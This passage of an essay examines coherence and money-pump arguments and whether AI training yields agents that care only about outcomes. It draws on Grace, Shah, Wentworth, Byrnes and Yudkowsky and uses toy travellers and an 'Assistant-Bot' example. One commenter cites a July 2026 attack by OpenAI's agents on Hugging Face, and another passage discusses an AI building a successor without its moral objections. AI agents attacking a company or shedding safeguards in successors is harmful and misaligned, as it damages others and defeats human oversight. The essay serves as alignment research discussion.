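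Laura and Cora, who has a preference cycle among the cities, differ only in their preferences. The simulation removes both at the same rate. If the company credited 200 dollars for every lap instead, both would score 1,050, compared with 1,000 for staying at home, and after 100 days more than 99 per cent of the travellers would be going round the Bay.

A money-pump argument has to use the agent's own preferences, because an outcome is soured only if it is worse in a respect she cares about. But it is easy to start from her preferences and end up measuring her loss by someone else's standard.

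### Losses that only an onlooker counts

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. The airline could boast of having money-pumped this customer, who ends up at home with less money. The customer isn't worried, because they wanted to spend a few days in Paris and then return home. They did end up with less money, but that gives the airline no grounds for calling the trip a mistake.

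Something similar happened in the discussion of *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the 2018 post in which Shah argued that any policy maximises some utility function. A reviewer suggested that coherence at least rules out agreeing to give away unlimited dollars for nothing. Shah answered that no theorem implies this. He might think the recipient was more capable than him and fully devoted to his goals, or he might value the recipient's happiness and think money was the best way to increase it. The reviewer then explained that the theorems in question rule out such gifts by axiom.

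Results derived from that axiom apply only to agents who care about dollars in the required way, and someone has to show separately that a given agent does.

### A process that grades outcomes

In 2026 a commenter under Shah's post argued that the appeal to histories misses the point of the money pump. The comment begins with a money pump like the pizza eater's, but with apples, bananas and cherries. The commenter says that in practice almost any reinforcement learning that scores later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles, and that natural selection does the same to organisms, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires.

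An AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but the commenter expects training to eliminate it. The commenter cites the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to carry out that attack.

This is a good reason to expect few circling agents wherever circling uses up something the training process scores. If only the final state counts and the rides are free, an agent can circle until the last day without lowering its score, as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows. If the process rewards every day spent in the right city, which is where the commuter wants to be, it will train agents to circle. Even when training removes circling, it does so in agents like Laura, whose preferences are consistent, so an agent's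 failure to survive training isn't evidence that it was irrational.

Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason still to be filled in. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave in the ways that worry people about AI. The commenter uses "outcomes" to mean how things turn out afterwards, which is narrower than its meaning in decision theory. Coherence can't establish the first part, because an agent might want to reject all planning and act at random, and be very good at satisfying that desire. The commenter considers it valid to argue instead that training can make an agent care about outcomes, and notes that developers already train AIs this way.

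The two commenters expect similar kinds of agents. The replier has a "very strong default expectation" that powerful AIs will care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knows of no theorem that rules out AIs that don't, and thinks this gap may be useful to people who want to make AI safe. Another comment in the thread describes how people overlook the gap. People who make coherence arguments usually claim that an agent could have done better by its own preferences. If "better" comes to mean better on a metric that depends only on future outcomes, it does follow that a coherent agent pursues outcomes, but the reasoning is then partly circular.

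Byrnes lists three reasons to expect AIs to care only about consequences: competition between agents, competition between preferences inside one agent, and training. He thinks all three do push in that direction. One of his critics restated the second reason in terms of successors. An AI that objects to committing murder itself may be willing to build a successor without that objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to live will make sure its successor wants that too.

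By this reasoning, Laura's taste for laps might not last long. If she builds a robot to earn her taxi fares, she has no reason to give it a love of riding round the Bay. But if she wants somebody to circle the Bay every day, she has a reason to give the robot that preference, even though it is still a preference about a history. Byrnes made this point in reply, with the example of wanting the world to keep a certain property continuously. So the argument is a bigger problem for preferences about one's own part in events than for preferences over histories in general.

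### Pressure on agents in conflict with themselves

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but denies that it is therefore useless for predicting behaviour. An argument can give us reason to think some behaviour is less likely without showing that it is impossible. And an agent isn't coherent just because an onlooker can invent a utility function for it. To be coherent, its behaviour has to fit the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

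She illustrates this with Assistant-Bot, a program that shops for its user. It buys a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, moves up to one with morning classes for 7, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week and can't go to the morning classes, so the changes waste 52 dollars a year. If the program likes agreeing to things, or prefers talking to the gym's sales program to ending the conversation, nothing has gone wrong from its point of view. But suppose it wants the user to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and weighs these wishes differently in different comparisons. Then its policy gives away money it would prefer to keep, and it has a reason to change.

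The same point applies to people. Two couples are sitting in parked cars. The first couple are enjoying themselves there. The second want to go out, but one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Grace expects the first couple to stay and the second to drive off eventually, when they have settled their quarrel.

She describes three routes by which such pressure could work. The agent may reform itself, its designers or a selection process may favour more coherent agents, or coherent agents may do better in competition. Only self-reform depends on a loss by the agent's own preferences. In one of her examples, you refuse to pay 13 dollars for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for 15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may consistently value red balls more on Tuesdays, and so lose nothing by its own preferences, but you still have a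 reason to change it because the two of you together could have done better.

Grace also guesses where self-reform leads. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on twelve than develop a passion for one particular sequence of trades, or for something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. Similarly, if Cora ever resolved her cycle, she would probably arrive at some ranking of the three cities. She could also make her behaviour coherent by coming to value laps at 200 dollars, but that is far from anything she wants now.

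Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. A commenter suggested that an agent might also escape it by using a simple trick against one particular money pump, as the traveller does when she refuses to buy back what she gave up. She then loses less and has less reason to revise her preferences.

Shah replied that he had been arguing against a different step. He thinks the argument for coherence works if we assume that an agent cares about something reasonably simple. He denied only that an agent's intelligence shows it cares about anything. The two then largely agreed that coherence might take an agent from having goals weakly to having them strongly, though neither knew how powerful the effect would be.

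Ngo, replying to Grace, questioned whether anyone knows what it means for a real agent to have the inner preferences she relies on. He compared utility to health points in a game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and the points might even help doctors decide whom to treat first, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not learn much about livers.

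Ngo's objection is strongest where we know least about how an agent works. Grace herself says that what counts as a preference might depend on whether it tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is close to a definition by behaviour. That definition may be enough for Cora and Laura, since changing the fares and selling the lap as a package reveals how they differ. The equivalent test is much less clear for a system when nobody knows how to question it or describe its options.

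### Why should the loser mind?

Self-reform also requires the agent to treat its loss as a reason to change. Grace says in a note that it isn't clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. She assumes it does, because people commonly take the arguments to imply this and because she thinks such creatures often do want to reform.

A forum post illustrates the difficulty with Yudkowsky's example of a pizza eater whose preferences go in a circle. After three swaps he ends up with the pizza he started with and a penny less, and he would rather have kept the penny. But he also considered each swap an improvement, and it is unclear why he should judge the result by comparing the end with the beginning rather than by adding up the steps.

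The post then makes the problem worse. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and 1 dollar, and also between an apple and 2 dollars. She can buy an apple for 2 dollars and sell it for 1. She was indifferent at both steps, and she has a dollar less. She can do this again, or do it in reverse and gain a dollar each time, so by steps to which she is indifferent she can get from any sum of money to any other. If a loaf of bread is worth 2 dollars to her, it is now worth one apple and also two. Her preferences then support the judgement that she should become more coherent, but they equally support the judgement that she should become less so. (The post allows that some inconsistencies may stay confined to a small part of what a person values.)

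Cora is in this position. Her limits for the three rides add up to 270 dollars, so she values a lap at 270 dollars when she judges it step by step, but at nothing when she judges it as a whole. The money-pump argument relies on her judgement of the whole. Gustafsson builds this into his premise that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free. If we accept the premise, he can criticise Cora's preferences whether or not she minds. But this criticism doesn't give her a motive to correct them, and the pressure from within that Grace describes depends on such a motive.

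Experiments on preference reversal suggest that people differ in whether they count going in circles as a loss. Chu and Chu's participants soon changed their answers, while the student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study kept to his.

### Coherence with respect to something

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell answer the charge that anything can count as a utility maximiser by saying that coherence concerns "utility over some specific stuff" rather than over anything whatever. In their theorem, that stuff is the final state. They compare this with an electric field. Positive and negative charges can produce any field if they may be placed anywhere, but in a vacuum, away from the charges, the laws of physics allow far fewer fields. Similarly, we can learn something from an agent's choices at places and times it doesn't care about directly, if it makes them for the sake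 of something further off.

Laura's lap is a poor way to have as much money as possible in San Francisco on Sunday night. She could agree with that and still take another lap, since that wasn't her aim. An observer specified that end, so failing to achieve it counts against her rationality only if she shares it.

A commenter objected that this replaces one difficulty with another. If we restrict the utility function to things people normally think about, such as resources, the agents that maximise it may well look dangerous, but we then need an argument that a superintelligent AI would be one of these agents. The commenter suspected that people switch between the harmless claim that some utility function fits an agent and the alarming claim that the agent pursues recognisable ends.

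Wentworth said that his older answer would have been that developers train systems to use resources efficiently because they care about those resources and can easily measure their use. That answer uses developers' goals to explain why some agents would be common. He now prefers an answer that doesn't mention resources. Most utility functions that fit a system's behaviour, he argues, are short-sighted and concern details of the world close to the system. If a system is to have a strong, directed effect on distant parts of the world, for instance by making and carrying out long-term plans, it must behave approximately as though it were maximising a utility function over those parts.

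The commenter was only partly satisfied, and objected that for any system, one can choose a way of describing the world that makes the system's effects far away and long afterwards the simplest to state. By that description, the system has been aiming at those effects all along. A third participant thought the limits of physical systems would rule out nearly all such artificial descriptions, but the commenter doubted it.

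Wentworth's newer answer explains better than the older one why coherence might matter, because many people want agents that can carry out long-term plans. But it doesn't count against a traveller who has no such plans. If Laura's interests end when she gets out of the third taxi, there is no distant state for her choices to be coherent about. If she is also saving for a house, she can set aside 150 dollars for a lap and use the rest of her money as efficiently as anyone else.

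### What did Yudkowsky mean?

Since the popular version of the argument is largely Yudkowsky's, people have also argued about which preferences he had in mind. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a post about the difficulty of aligning AI, Byrnes listed "consequentialist preferences" as one of three apparent disagreements with Yudkowsky. In 2025 Byrnes and two commenters debated whether Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to care purely about future states.

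One commenter thought this attributed an absurdly strong view to Yudkowsky, since nobody claims that rational people can't visit a theme park when they could save the money for later. The commenter reread *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and found that Yudkowsky usually says what the people in his examples want. In a hospital story, for example, he stipulates that Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, and cares about every life equally. He also grants that someone may prefer some apples to others. He doesn't say what the eater in the pizza story wants, but the commenter thought it was obvious.

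The best evidence for this reading is a passage about people who will pay to feel certain while they make a decision. That preference isn't about the distant future, yet Yudkowsky says there is nothing "mathematically improper" about it. He asks whether the feeling is worth more to the person than what the decision is about. It might be when buying a stuffed animal, but probably isn't when lives are at stake. He is appealing to the person's own values, as a money-pump argument should. One could ask Laura the same question about her 200 dollars, and she would be entitled to answer that the lap is worth it.

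Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky's essay either contains errors or assumes, without saying so, that the AI cares about future states. The essay discusses whether humans could see an AI working against its own goals. Byrnes argued that if utility may range over whole histories, no onlooker could ever see this, because every sequence of actions is the best one for some utility function. The commenter accepted neither option, and said that we usually have some idea of an agent's goals before we watch it, because we know what people are like and what they tell us, and because an AI that is useful for many tasks can't have just any goal. In the commenter's view, arguments about coherence come in only after we have that idea.

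The second commenter held that Yudkowsky had always meant preferences over whole courses of events, and that by "consequentialism" he meant roughly the search for ways to bring about what one wants. On this view, it isn't enough to say that an AI could have some preference over histories. One has to write down the utility function, and may find it too complicated for training to be likely to produce. That is again a reason to expect few such agents, but it applies more strongly to Shah's table of ones and zeros for an arbitrary policy, which would be enormously long, than to a preference as simple as "200 dollars a lap, minus the fares".

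Byrnes was not persuaded about Yudkowsky, but he added a caveat to his article and stopped making the claim. He guessed that Yudkowsky would answer correctly if asked directly what a utility function can range over, but had not applied that answer in the rest of his thinking. The first commenter admitted misreading the same essays for a year or two and thinking they proved more about the risks of AI than they do.
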